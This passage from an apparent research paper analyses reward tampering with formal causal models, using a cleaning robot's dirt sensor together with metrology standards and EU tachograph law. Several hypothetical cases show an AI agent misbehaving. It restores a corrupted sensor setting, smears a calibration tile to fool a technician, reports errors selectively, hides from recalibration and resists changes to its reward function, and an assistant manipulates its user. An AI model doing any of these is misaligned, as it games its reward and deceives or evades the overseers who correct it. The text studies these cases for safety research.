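| Expected drift, 2.5 points by month 5 | None | None |
| Anything within tolerance | Both, ranked equally | Drift only |

The tie in the last row is strange because only removing the drift would have helped. Under the 2005 version, drift and heat rank equally because they share the witness (1.5, 0, 0), in which the sensor is within tolerance and the robot runs cool, and neither has a more normal witness. If causal judgments are supposed to pick out what to correct, as Hitchcock and Knobe think, the 2015 version does better in this case.

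The middle row is worse, because under either version nothing counts as a cause of the 3.5-point error, even though expected drift has taken the sensor out of tolerance. NIST requires materials and construction that make lasting accuracy probable under normal service conditions, so a device could age exactly as its makers predicted and still fail to meet the code. A modeller who wants to use expected drift as the default could cap it at the two-point tolerance. Drift would then count as a cause from the month it passed that limit.

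### Breaking a worn-out sensor

Wear can also be total. Suppose the sensor's lens has become so cloudy with age that it no longer detects dirt. On the same night, the robot knocks the sensor against a door frame and cracks it, which would also have stopped it from detecting dirt. The floor is filthy, and the robot gets a reward of 1. The equation is

Corrupt = max(Worn, Broken).

This case has the same form as the forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. In the order (Worn, Broken, Corrupt), the actual world is (1, 1, 1). Under the 2005 version, wear and breakage are each a cause, with (0, 0, 0) as the only witness for both. Under the 2015 version, the two together are a cause, with the same witness.

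If an unworn sensor is the default, the witness (0, 0, 0) is more normal than the actual world in both respects, and the robot's blow counts as a cause, or as part of one in the 2015 version. But if people expect a sensor to be worn out at this age, the witness is more normal in one respect, because the robot has not broken anything, and less normal in the other, because an old sensor is as good as new. The witness and the actual world are then incomparable, so nothing counts as a cause under the definition. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find the same result especially counterintuitive in their antidote case, but it is harder to accept here, because it implies that a robot that smashed only worn-out sensors would never cause a corrupt reward.

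A modeller might still rank the two worlds, but no ranking can single out the robot's breakage as the cause, because the wear has the same witness. Suppose the modeller judges that a robot breaking its own sensor is a much greater departure from the norm than an old sensor in unusually good condition. The witness would then be more normal than the actual world, and both the breakage and the wear would be causes.

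More detail about the mechanism can help. Suppose the robot tears out the sensor's cable instead, and the reward program treats a missing signal as a clean floor. Let Signal be 1 if the cloudy lens's false reading reaches the program. The equations are

Signal = min(Worn, 1 − Broken) and Corrupt = max(Signal, Broken).

The false reading never arrives, much as the backup assassin never poisons the drink, so the robot's action is now the only cause under both versions of the plain definition. If wear is the default, the action still fails the normality test, because its witnesses involve either an old sensor that isn't worn or a worn sensor that sends no false reading. However, a modeller who ranks the breakage as the greater departure from normal can now name the robot's action as a cause without also naming the wear.

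There are also reasons not to treat a worn-out sensor as normal. Participants in the vending-machine experiment treated a malfunction as a departure from the norm even when they expected it. Handbook 44 allows limited deterioration, but NIST requires owners to repair or renew defective parts and forbids them to adjust a device to compensate for badly worn ones. On this view, if most sensors are worn out after six years, that would be a reason to replace them after five.

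### The service that never took place

If the sensor should have had a service before month 5, it seems natural to say that the missed service caused the corrupt reward. Suppose the robot stays cool this time, so the drift of 2.5 points is the whole error, and a service in month 4 would have reset the sensor. Then

Corrupt = Aged × (1 − Serviced).

The equation for the unwatered flowers has the same form, with hot weather in place of ageing and watering in place of the service. In the order (Aged, Serviced, Corrupt), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the ageing is (0, 0, 0), a sensor that never drifted, and the witness for the missed service is (1, 1, 0), a sensor that aged but was serviced.

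Halpern and Hitchcock use the flower example to represent four views of omissions as different normality orderings. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes, which amounts to treating an absence as always more typical than an action. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions are genuine causes. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give omissions a secondary status. Sarah McGrath holds that an omission is a cause if the person was supposed to act. Applying any of these views to a sensor also requires deciding whether ageing is a departure from the norm.

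| View of omissions | Causes if the calibrated state is the norm | Causes if ageing is the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Ageing only | None |
| Genuine causes | Both, about equal | Missed service only |
| Secondary causes | Both, ageing first | Missed service only |
| Causes if someone was supposed to act, and the service was due | Both, unranked | Missed service only |

The right-hand column fits the way maintenance works. People service sensors because they expect them to age, so they have little reason to blame the ageing when a service is missed. Only the view that omissions are never causes leads to a different answer, and it leaves the corrupt reward without a cause. That view also depends on a clear line between actions and omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether someone who survives poison gas by holding their breath has done something or merely not breathed. Similarly,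 one could say that an office that runs a robot past its service date used a faulty machine or failed to stop it.

Treating all omissions as causes has the opposite drawback. If the technician's failure to service the sensor is a cause, so is the failure of everyone else who could have serviced it, just as every neighbour's failure to water the flowers would count as a cause. McGrath's condition excludes these people because servicing the sensor was not their job.

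Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether people can escape responsibility by becoming known for negligence, as when a neighbour agrees to water the flowers but is so unreliable that nobody expects it to happen. Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch is that the neighbour would be just as much to blame morally but would seem less of a cause, because people would shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose the neighbour. If this is right, then in the robot example people would also assign some causal responsibility to the office manager for hiring a technician who rarely turns up.

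The time between a missed service and its effects may matter too. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match aboard a ship ignited some rum, the ship burned, the insurer lost heavily and an insurance executive killed himself. The court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a legal cause of his death. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model the match is still a cause, but a weaker one than the insurer's loss. The match leads to the death only if several other unusual conditions hold, such as rum being nearby and that company insuring the ship, so the witness for the match must include them all. Similarly, if a missed service in January leads to a corrupt reward in May only because of unusually heavy use and an unusually hot night, the sensor's condition in May should rank above the missed service as a cause.

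Another approach is to build the duty into the choice of variables. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for investigating accidents among groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of the commands they send each other and turns it into a causal model. The model has a variable for each recorded command and for each required intervention that nobody made, such as a halt command that a supervisor never sent. Each variable for a missed intervention is tied to a particular duty, so the technician's missed service would get one if the service was a duty, but the inaction of everyone else in the building would not.

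Du and Chen follow the law of negligence and report four findings separately: which duties applied, who breached them, whether a breach made a difference to the outcome, and what harm resulted. They test the third with the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and no normality ordering. For the hot night in month 5, suppose the technician had a duty to service the sensor, the robot had a duty to keep its motor cool, and both breached their duties. The technician's breach made a difference, because a service in month 4 would have kept the total error within two points. The robot's breach made no difference, because the reward would have been corrupt even without the heat.

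Du and Chen also grade causes. If X is a minimal set of events that form a cause, and W is the set of other variables held at their actual values to show it, the degree of responsibility is

1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in each set. The missed service in month 5 has degree 1, since it passes the but-for test alone. If a technician should have replaced the worn-out sensor that the robot cracked, the missed replacement and the blow each have degree 1/2, because the reward would have been correct only without both. These degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. In month 3, the drift and the heat would each have degree 1.

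In tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a language model acting as judge. On a benchmark based on public records of robot accidents, it assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the judges always named someone. Ageing hardware is a harder case. Du and Chen assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and they acknowledge that an auditor working from the record cannot detect influence through the shared environment. The auditor would therefore miss a lens that slowly clouds over unless somebody logs its condition. Their guarantee that an agent who follows the rules is never found culpable also depends on which duties are registered, so if the office never registered a duty to service the sensor, nobody breaches a duty by neglecting it.

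### Many small errors

Drift can also cause harm that builds up from small contributions, each of which seems acceptable. Suppose the robot stays cool and nobody services the sensor. The sensor drifts half a point each month, so after five months the drift is 2.5 points. If each month's drift has its own variable, all five months pass the but-for test and have degree 1, because removing any one of them would bring the total back to two points. Month 5 is no more to blame than the others, even though the error passed two points that month, because the total is the same in any order.

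Each month's contribution appears less responsible as the error grows. By month 6 the error is three points, and removing one month is no longer enough to bring it within tolerance. Under the 2015 version, each pair of months is a cause, and each month's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. By month 12 the error is six points and eight months must be removed, so each month's degree is only 1/8.

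Du and Chen address one form of this problem by merging an agent's commands when they act jointly, so that the agent cannot lower its degree by splitting one command into many. If physical damage were treated the same way, eight small knocks from one robot could count as a single cause of degree 1. If eight robots each knocked a shared sensor once, each would still have a degree of 1/8.

The choice of norms can determine whether each month's drift counts as a cause of the total error. If the expected drift is half a point a month, every witness is less normal than the actual world, and the error has no cause. If any monthly drift from zero to half a point is equally normal, the witnesses are as normal as the actual world, and all the months are causes of equal rank. A modeller who treats every small error as the default, rather than merely allowing it, will therefore find no cause for the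 total error.

A norm for the total error can help, as long as someone can check it without first knowing the error's cause. Under NIST's Handbook 44, for example, the devices at a business are not properly maintained if most of their errors favour the business using them, even if every error is within tolerance. Suppose a cleaning company runs ten robots in one building, earns a bonus for high scores, and has sensors that all read between one and two points high. The company would fail to meet this rule even though each sensor would pass its own test.

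Engineers can also divide the tolerance among the contributors in advance. If the shares add up to two points, the total can exceed two points only if at least one contributor exceeds its share. Bringing every such contributor back within its share would correct the total, so there is always a cause under the definition. In the drift example, giving one point each to drift and heat would reverse the ranking for month 3 and put drift first, because drift is over its share at 1.5 points while heat is exactly at its limit. The method works only for contributors that the engineers have thought of, and the shares shrink quickly as contributors are added. With twenty contributors, each would get a tenth of a point, which may cost more to guarantee than the office is willing to pay.

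## Recalibration and replacement

Servicing a sensor may change which setting counts as the intended one, as well as the setting itself. Suppose a technician finds that a cleaning robot's dirt sensor has read three points too high since it left the factory, and lowers its readings by three. That night the robot restores the factory setting. The robot has repaired the sensor if the factory setting still counts as the intended one, but has corrupted it if the technician's setting now does.

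The everyday word "recalibration" covers both calibration and adjustment, which metrologists treat as separate activities. JCGM's vocabulary defines calibration as an operation with two steps, first comparing an instrument's readings with values from measurement standards, then using the comparison to establish how to get a measurement result from a reading. Neither step changes the instrument, but adjustment does. The vocabulary's entry for *adjustment of a measuring system* defines it as a set of operations that make an instrument give prescribed readings for given values of what it measures. The instrument must be calibrated before adjustment and usually needs calibrating again afterwards.

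For the dirt sensor, the technician might lay out test tiles with known scores. If the sensor reads 63 on a tile that should score 60 and 91 on one that should score 88, it is three points too high on both, and an offset adjustment should remove the error. The technician could instead have the reward program subtract three from every reading. Either method corrects the rewards, but using both would make the scores three points too low, so somebody has to record which one the technician chose.

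### Two readings of "intended"

"As its designers intended" can refer to the setting they intended when the robot went into service, or to whatever setting the people in charge intend now. As before, D is 1 if the floor deserves only 88 and 0 if the robot gets it to 95. Let B be 1 if the robot has put back the factory setting and 0 if the technician's setting is still in place. With the technician's setting, the poor floor reads 88 and earns 0, as it should. With the factory setting, it reads 91 and earns 1. The equation is

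Error = min(D, B).

The poor cleaning is a cause of the undeserved reward on either reading. On the first reading, the factory setting is the default, so a world where the sensor keeps the technician's setting is less normal than the actual one. The robot's change is therefore not a cause. On the second reading, that world is more normal than the actual one, so the robot's change is also a cause.

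A rule against touching the sensor might not alter the first verdict. If the robot obeys the rule, the world is more normal in that respect but less normal in another, because the sensor is not at its factory setting. Unless the modeller has a reason to rank this world against the one where the robot breaks the rule, the two are incomparable, and the robot's change still doesn't count as a cause.

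The first reading also implies that the technician took the sensor out of its intact state by making it accurate. A defender could reasonably reply that the designers intended accuracy and chose the factory setting only as a means to it. But then the designers' intention concerns the sensor's purpose, which the technician fulfilled better than the factory did. With this defense, both readings count the robot's change as corruption.

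They still disagree when the office wants something the designers didn't. Suppose the designers gave all dirt equal weight, and the office manager decides that coffee stains should count double. The technician reweights the sensor, and a floor that used to score 91 now scores 87. The old reading was accurate by the standard of the time. If the manager has replaced the designers in deciding what reward a floor should get, the true reward for this floor has changed from 1 to 0.

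Kumar and colleagues separate these two jobs in REALab. An environment designer specifies the true reward, used only to evaluate the agent, while an agent designer chooses the feedback the agent learns from. In their terms, a technician who removes a three-point error changes the feedback, and a manager who doubles the weight of coffee stains changes the task.

### A default with a date

Both readings fit into one rule if the default has a time index. Let a_t be the adjustment on day t, in points, so that the sensor reads the deserved score plus 3 + a_t. The factory setting is 0 and the technician's is −3. Let d_t be the default adjustment on that day. Then

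d_t = u if an authorised person sets the adjustment to u on day t by the approved procedure, and d_t = d_{t−1} otherwise.

The sensor is at its default setting when a_t is within tolerance of d_t. On the first reading of "intended", nobody has the authority to change the default, so d_t is always 0. On the second, d_t becomes −3 on the day of the technician's visit. The robot then moves a_t back to 0, but d_t stays at −3 because the robot has no authority to change it.

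In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues index the implemented reward function by time but not the intended one, because they assume a single fixed task for simplicity. The default d_t is a separate quantity, the setting the sensor is currently supposed to have, which may still differ from what the designers ultimately want.

The rule depends on how well the office specifies who may recalibrate the sensor and what steps they must follow. The office might authorise two technicians and require them to calibrate the sensor on test tiles, adjust it, calibrate it again, and log the date with the old and new settings. An investigator looking into Tuesday's reward needs the log to find the default that was in force that day.

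An update should not normally apply to earlier days, or people could rewrite the norm once they knew what had gone wrong. But the sensor also read three points high before the visit, and under the rule it was at its default then, so the robot's poor cleaning would be the only cause of any undeserved reward from that period. To include the factory's mistake as a cause, a modeller would need a separate variable for the factory's choice of setting, like the one for the designers' choice of an unshielded lens.

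### Reports, deception and avoidance

The robot can influence the default without touching the sensor. In the most innocent case, it reports the high readings, and the technician lowers the sensor's readings by three. The report is a cause of the adjustment, but it isn't tampering if the designers allowed for such reports, and the recalibrated sensor is as valid a default as any other.

Selective reports are more troublesome. Suppose the sensor drifts up in some months and down in others, and the robot reports only the low readings, which reduce its reward. Its reports are true and the resulting adjustments are correct, but the errors in its favour go uncorrected. The default setting is still accurate, so the high readings still count as departures from it. If the robot was supposed to report every error it found, its silence about the high readings is also a cause of the undeserved rewards.

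Now suppose the sensor is accurate and the robot wants it to read high. Before the technician arrives, the robot smears a test tile labelled 90 so that it deserves only 84. The sensor correctly reads 84, and the technician, who trusts the label, adjusts the sensor to read six points higher. A floor that deserves 88 will now read 94. The technician had the authority and followed every step, so the rule as written makes this setting the new default. The deception then doesn't count as a cause of the error, because a world without it would be more normal in one way (the robot is honest) but less normal in another (the sensor isn't at its new default).

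The rule therefore also needs to require that the robot has not interfered with anything the technician relied on. The update is then void, and the old default stays in force. Everitt and colleagues' intended conditions typically include a similar one for feedback. If technicians typically do what the tiles indicate, the deception is a cause of the error under both the 2005 and 2015 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. The technician's adjustment is a cause only under the 2005 version, because the 2015 version would require a scenario in which the technician sees a tile read six points low and does nothing.

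The same condition is needed when the reward sensor is a person. Kumar and colleagues describe an automated assistant that gets its user hooked on games, because a user with predictable wants is easier to please and gives higher ratings. They define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". The ratings the user gives after being manipulated therefore don't determine the true reward, even though they may be sincere and come from the one person entitled to give them.

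A blanket ban on influencing the reward function would go too far, because it would also rule out honest reports about a faulty sensor, which the office wants to keep. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that most earlier work concentrated on removing every incentive for an agent to influence its reward function. The paper examines what to optimise when some of the changes may be legitimate.

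Everitt and colleagues discuss a method that could make this distinction. The agent works out what its reward program would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues that reward. In their example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Under a similar rule for defaults, the default would be the setting that the technician would have chosen if the robot had kept to some harmless routine. Smearing the tile could not change the default, because no harmless routine includes it. But if the routine is to sit in the charging dock, honest reports could not change the default either, because the technician would never have heard about the error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore a real update for this reason.

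### Walking around the user

A robot that avoids the technician leaves both the sensor and the default as they were. Walking around the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, which breaks the intended conditions, is the same kind of avoidance. The reward in the grid at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area),

where each Θ is either 1 or −1. The program wrongly starts with −1 for diamonds and 1 for rocks. A visit to the user corrects both values, and stepping on a tile flips one of them.

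Everitt and colleagues work out what the best strategy would be for agents with different objectives.

| What the agent tries to do | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Get as much observed reward as possible | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Satisfy its current reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Satisfy its current reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
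| Learn the intended reward function from a user it trusts | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agents in the middle two rows both judge imagined futures by their current reward function. They differ in whether they expect their later selves to follow a changed reward function. An agent that expects this has a reason to prevent the change, because a later self that wanted diamonds would undo its work with the rocks. An agent that plans as if it would keep its current goal has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for the user to be able to change it.

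The rock collector differs slightly from the robot in the opening example. It would hide from the technician, but once the technician had changed its setting, it would guard the new one just as firmly, since that would now be its current reward function. A robot that restores the factory setting must have a different goal, such as more observed reward.

Suppose the dirt sensor still has its factory setting, and the robot hides whenever the technician is due. A modeller who looks only at the sensor will find it at its default, because nobody has updated anything. The hiding can still be a cause. If the robot had been available, as it was supposed to be, the technician would have lowered the sensor and the poor floor would have earned 0. The different setting doesn't make that world less normal, because the default would have changed too. If the modeller instead fixes the default at the factory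 setting, that world becomes more normal in one respect, since the robot is available, but less normal in another, since the sensor is no longer at its default. Hiding from the technician would then never be a cause.

Sometimes the office knows the right setting before it visits the robot. If it orders all sensors of this model to be lowered by three from Monday, and the robot hides until Friday, the default should still change on Monday, because otherwise the robot could keep the old norm in force by hiding. When only a visit can reveal the right setting, there is no earlier date to use, so the only safeguard against such a delay is the requirement that the robot be available for the visit.

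### Device and role

When the office replaces the sensor, the old sensor's norm could stay with that device or pass to whichever device now fills its role of turning the floor's condition into a score the reward program can use.

A replacement sensor needs a new calibration even if it is the same model as the old one. Suppose the robot's memory holds the adjustment of −3, and the new sensor happens to be accurate without it. The sensor will now read three points low, so a floor that should score 92 will score 89 and earn 0 instead of 1. The new part works correctly, but the technician authorised the adjustment for a device that needed it. The mapping from floor to score is a norm for any device in that role, while the adjustment that achieves it is specific to one device, so the old d_t should lapse when that device is removed.

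An upgraded part can break the role while working perfectly. Suppose the new sensor reports scores from 0 to 1,000, and the reward program still pays out at 90. A floor that deserves 50 now reads 500 and earns a reward of 1, as does any floor that deserves 9 or more. Let N be 1 if the robot has the new sensor and 0 if it has the old one, and let P be 1 if the program still expects the old scale and 0 if its threshold is 900. For a floor that deserves 50, the equation is

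Error = min(N, P).

The sensor is intact by the norm for the device, because its makers intended it to read 500, but it isn't intact by the norm for its role until someone changes the program or converts the scale. The two norms suggest different repairs, and the choice between them may depend on who approved the upgrade. If the office ordered the new sensor and told the programmers to prepare for it, the new sensor is the default and the out-of-date program is the only cause. If a supplier substituted the part without telling anyone, the program was as it should have been and the substitution is the only cause.

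The hardest case is one where the robot replaces a sensor part without permission and the new part is just as accurate as the old one. The sensor is intact if judged by its state, since the mapping and the rewards are both correct, but it is a deviation if judged by its history. In the terms used so far, the robot has tampered with the reward process without corrupting the reward.

The definitions that Everitt and colleagues give for the two kinds of reward tampering lead to different results here. The new part keeps the relation between world and observation inside its intended range, so the robot has not tampered with the input to its reward function. For tampering with the function itself, however, a broken condition is enough, even if the result is good. In the grid, an agent could step once on each of the two tiles, changing the diamond value from −1 to 1 and the rock value from 1 to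 −1, the values the user would have set. The agent would still have tampered with its reward function, even though it ended up with the intended one.

The lack of permission may not matter to a later causal verdict. If glare from the lamp blinds the unauthorised part, it would also have blinded an authorised part of the same model, so the missing permission made no difference. As with the colour of the casing, the modeller should use separate variables for the permission and the reading. But the way a part was installed can cause an error later. Suppose the technician services sensors from a list of serial numbers. The robot's spare isn't on the list, so it misses its service, drifts and corrupts a reward in month 5. The unauthorised swap is a cause of this error, because if the robot had asked for a replacement, the new part would have been on the list.

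The sensor's history also affects what people can know before anyone tests it. A robot that can install an accurate sensor can probably also install one that overstates the robot's performance, and people in the office can't tell which it installed until someone checks the sensor with the test tiles.

### Seals, workshops and plaques

European transport law deals with similar problems. Lorries and coaches carry tachographs, devices that record speed, distance and drivers' activities so that inspectors can enforce limits on driving time. A driver or an employer may gain from a false record, and both spend far more time with the device than any inspector does. The main rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), which is still in force. The European Union lists the consolidated text of 31 December 2024 as current.

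Under the regulation, only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. They check that it works and then seal it. Approved fitters and workshops may break a seal to repair, maintain or recalibrate the device, and trained control officers may break one for an inspection. A mechanic may also break a seal if a vehicle repair requires it, but the vehicle must then carry a written statement of the time and reason. An approved fitter or workshop must replace the seal within seven days. Before the seal is replaced, an approved workshop must check and calibrate the tachograph, unless an officer broke the seal for an inspection. A period without a seal is thus a reason to test the device again, even if nobody suspects an error.

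"Calibration" has a wider sense here than it does for JCGM. It means updating or confirming the vehicle's parameters with a workshop card, a smart card that identifies the workshop's staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) gives more detailed rules, under which calibration includes setting the constant of the recording equipment, k, to match the characteristic coefficient of the vehicle, w, both in impulses per kilometre. If a vehicle sends 8,000 impulses per kilometre and the equipment counts 10,000 as a kilometre, a lorry driving at 100 km/h will appear to be doing 80. The error comes from the mismatch rather than from either number alone, as with the upgraded dirt sensor and its reward program, so the norm has to cover both together.

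After every inspection, a workshop replaces the plaque. The European Commission requires the new one to show the workshop's name, the values of w and k, the effective circumference of the tyres, the date of measurement and the serial numbers of the seals. The plaque in effect displays the current default publicly. A 2020 version of the annex, since amended, also requires the device to store its 20 most recent calibrations, each with its purpose, the workshop card number, the parameters, and the old and new values of the clock and odometer (European Union, 2020).

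The law applies the norm partly to whichever sensor fills the role and partly to the particular device. A workshop can pair a new motion sensor with the recording unit, which stores the serial number and date for each of the last 20 pairings. At an inspection, the European Commission requires the workshop to compare the sensor plugged into the gearbox with the one registered in the unit. A sensor that a driver had fitted privately would fail this comparison even if it was accurate. The inspection, which must take place at least every two years, lists proper working and intact seals as separate items, so a tachograph that works properly can still fail because a seal has been broken.

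Whether an interruption counts as abnormal also depends on the circumstances, since one that would be suspicious on the road is ordinary in a workshop. In the 2020 version, the device records an event if the power supply to the motion sensor fails for more than 200 milliseconds, unless the device is in calibration or control mode.

If the device's clock differs from satellite time by more than a minute, the device records the conflict and is permitted to correct the clock itself. An office could make a similar exception for its robot, perhaps by letting it reset the sensor's zero each morning on a sealed test tile, as long as it logs the change. Under the rule for d_t, the robot would then be an authorised party for that adjustment only.

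### When the authorised setting is wrong

One objection is that authority doesn't make a measurement correct. Suppose the dirt sensor still reads three points high, but one of the technician's test tiles is labeled 88 when its true score is 90. The sensor reads 93, so the technician lowers it by five. The second calibration uses the same tile, and the sensor gives the expected 88. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the sensor now reads two points low.

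That night the robot gets the floor to 91, which deserves a reward, but the sensor reads 89 and the robot receives 0. If the authorised setting is the default, a world with an accurate sensor is less normal than the actual one, so the setting is not a cause. The error would also have disappeared if the robot had got the floor to 95, and a floor at 95 is just as acceptable as one at 91. Treating the authorised setting as the default therefore wrongly implies that the only cause of the error is that the robot did not clean better than it had to.

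The objection shows that authority cannot be the only test of whether a sensor is intact, but authority may still be relevant. Accuracy can determine whether the mapping from floor to score is intact, while authority determines who may change it. On this view, the technician's setting departs from the norm and is a cause of the missing reward, and an investigator can trace the setting back to the mislabelled tile. If the robot notices the problem and quietly raises the sensor's score by two, the sensor is intact again, but the robot has tampered with it. The opening example is easier because the technician's setting was both accurate and authorised, and the robot's was neither.

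Tachograph law separates the two questions similarly. A control officer who reasonably suspects fraud can send a vehicle to an authorised workshop to check that the calibration parameters are correct, so an earlier workshop's entry is not final. The European Union also requires audits of approved workshops at least every two years, unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of them each year, and measures against conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies.

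The driver, however, isn't allowed to correct the tachograph. If it breaks down, the company must have an approved fitter or workshop repair it, on the road if the vehicle can't get back within a week. Until then, the driver writes down by hand whatever the device fails to record. A robot with a badly set reward sensor could similarly report the fault, mark its recent rewards as doubtful and leave the setting alone.

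This policy allows some wrong rewards that the robot could have prevented, because the robot may be mistaken about which settings are wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe the same risk for an agent that tries to learn the intended reward function directly. Such an agent ignores updates that it judges uninformative. This does no harm if an update really is wrong, but the agent may misjudge it if its designers gave it a poor model of how the user's updates relate to what the user wants. A robot with a similarly poor model of its technicians would override a good one as confidently as a bad one.

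Accuracy also requires a standard that doesn't depend on whoever is in charge. For dust, a second set of test tiles would provide one and reveal the bad label, and a programmer who finds an error in a test file often has a similar check. There is no such standard for the double weight on coffee stains, so if the robot restores the old weights, testing more tiles can't establish that 87 was the right score and 91 the wrong one. An investigator can check only whether the manager was entitled to make the decision and whether the robot did anything improper to bring it about.

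## The sensor's state inside or outside the causal model

Nearly every model so far has given the sensor's state its own variable. A modeller can also treat that state as exogenous background, but then a broken sensor cannot be a cause, because only endogenous variables can be causes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) builds this rule into its definition, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) suggests that the rule may explain a distinction lawyers make between conditions and causes. Conditions, such as the oxygen in the air, would be exogenous, and potential causes would be endogenous.

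If the sensor's state is exogenous, the model can't treat an intact sensor as the default. The normality ordering ranks worlds, and Halpern (2014) stresses in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that a world assigns values only to the endogenous variables. Worlds therefore can't differ in the sensor's state, so the ordering can't rank a world with an intact sensor above one with a broken sensor.

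Leaving the sensor outside the model can hide a weakness in a design. Chockler and Halpern suggest measuring how well a system tolerates faults by finding each component's degree of responsibility for an outcome. A component with degree 1 is critical, because changing it alone would change the outcome. A sensor outside the model has degree 0, even if every reward depends on it.

### Four places for a fault

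A modeller who knows that a sensor is broken can build that fact into an equation, much as the forest-fire equations presuppose oxygen. But if somebody repairs the sensor, the modeller needs a new equation.

Making the sensor's state an exogenous variable avoids this problem, although the fault still can't be a cause. One equation covers both a broken sensor and a working one, and the context determines which the robot has.

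The fault can be a cause, and can have an intact default, if it is endogenous. It may depend only on things outside the model, such as a manufacturing defect, or the robot's action may be one of its parents, which means that the action appears in the equation for the fault. The action can be a cause of the fault only in the second case.

In a corrupt reward MDP, the corruption function is a fixed part of the environment. The shower's short-circuiting of the sensor is built into the equation for the observed reward, and only the robot's presence in the shower varies. Such a model can count the robot's visit as a cause, but not the sensor's poor insulation, which would need a separate variable. The observation parameter Θ_t in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper is a separate variable. The agent can push it out of its intended range, so it is endogenous, with the agent's action as a parent.

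### The wetted sensor

Suppose the cleaning robot drives through a puddle and the water breaks its dirt sensor. The sensor now detects no dirt, and the robot collects a reward of 1 on a filthy floor. Let W be 1 if the robot drives through the puddle, S be 1 if the sensor is broken, and K be 1 if the reward is corrupt. The floor stays dirty throughout. If the fault is endogenous and depends on the robot's action, the equations are

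S = W and K = S.

Without norms, the robot's drive into the puddle and the sensor's fault are both causes of the incorrect reward. The sensor would have kept working if the robot had avoided the puddle, and the reward would have been correct if the sensor had kept working in the puddle, perhaps under a waterproof cover.

If the modeller makes the fault exogenous instead, K depends only on the context, not on W. This rules out the robot as a cause by assumption, but the model is wrong. An engineer could send an identical robot around the puddle and find that its reward stays correct. With only W and K in the model, the correct equation is K = W, which makes the drive a cause. The modeller could keep the fault exogenous by also removing W, but a model with no variable for what the robot did can't be used to show that the robot was not a cause.

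When norms are included, whether the fault counts as a cause depends on whether the sensor was supposed to survive a puddle. In the order (W, S, K), the actual world is (1, 1, 1). Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the only witness for the fault is (1, 0, 0), where the sensor gets wet and keeps working. If the manufacturer rated the sensor for wet floors, this witness is more normal than the actual world, and the fault is a cause. If the sensor was never meant to get wet, we would expect water to break it, so the witness is less normal and the fault is not a cause. The drive is then the only cause, as long as the robot was supposed to avoid the puddle. The 2005 version would still count the fault as well, because the drive's witness, (0, 0, 0), is also a witness for the fault under that version.

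### A sensor that was already broken

Now suppose the office's storeroom has its own dirt sensor on the wall, which rewards the robot for work done there. The sensor has been stuck at its highest reading since before the robot arrived. The robot enters the storeroom and collects the maximum reward on a filthy floor. Let S be 1 if the storeroom sensor is stuck and E be 1 if the robot enters. The equation is

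K = min(S, E),

which has the same form as the one for the lamp and the shield.

If the fault is exogenous or built into the equation, the only possible cause of the corrupt reward is the robot's entry into the storeroom. If the cleaning plan sends the robot there, the entry is not a cause either, because a world where the robot stays out is less normal than the actual one. The corrupt reward would then have no cause, even though the sensor has been broken for months.

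If the fault is endogenous and the sensor is intact by default, the fault is a cause. If the office neither expects the robot to enter nor forbids it, the entry is also a cause, but it ranks below the fault, just as the lamp work ranked second when the robot was free to clean under the lamp or elsewhere. A repair company that had neglected the sensor would therefore prefer a model in which the fault is exogenous.

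The next table gives the verdicts for both stories without norms, with u standing for the exogenous state of the sensor.

| Placement of the fault | Puddle | Causes | Storeroom | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into an equation | K = W | Drive | K = E | Entry |
| Exogenous | K = u | None | K = min(u, E) | Entry |
| Endogenous, independent of the robot | S = u, K = S | Fault | S = u, K = min(S, E) | Fault and entry |
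| Endogenous, dependent on the robot | S = W, K = S | Drive and fault | S = E, K = min(S, E) | Fault and entry |

A test could show that three of these eight models are wrong. Two imply that the puddle made no difference to the sensor. The third, the last model for the storeroom, implies that the wall sensor would have worked if the robot had stayed away. The other five make correct predictions about their own variables. Three correct models remain for the storeroom, and they differ on whether the fault was a cause.

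### Choosing the variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, write that there is no uniquely correct set of variables. In their example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and a modeller can reach it by choosing suitable variables. But the modeller still has to justify the choice, and some choices lead to equations that are misleading or make no sense.

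A common mistake is to use a single variable for a state that changes. Suppose the robot stops driving through puddles once its sensor breaks. With one variable for the sensor, the equations would be W = 1 − S and S = W, which have no solution. Halpern and Hitchcock find the same problem in a story about a man who goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and whose unattended campfire then starts a forest fire. They solve it by using separate variables for the forest in May and in June. The robot's modeller likewise needs separate variables for the sensor before and after the puddle.

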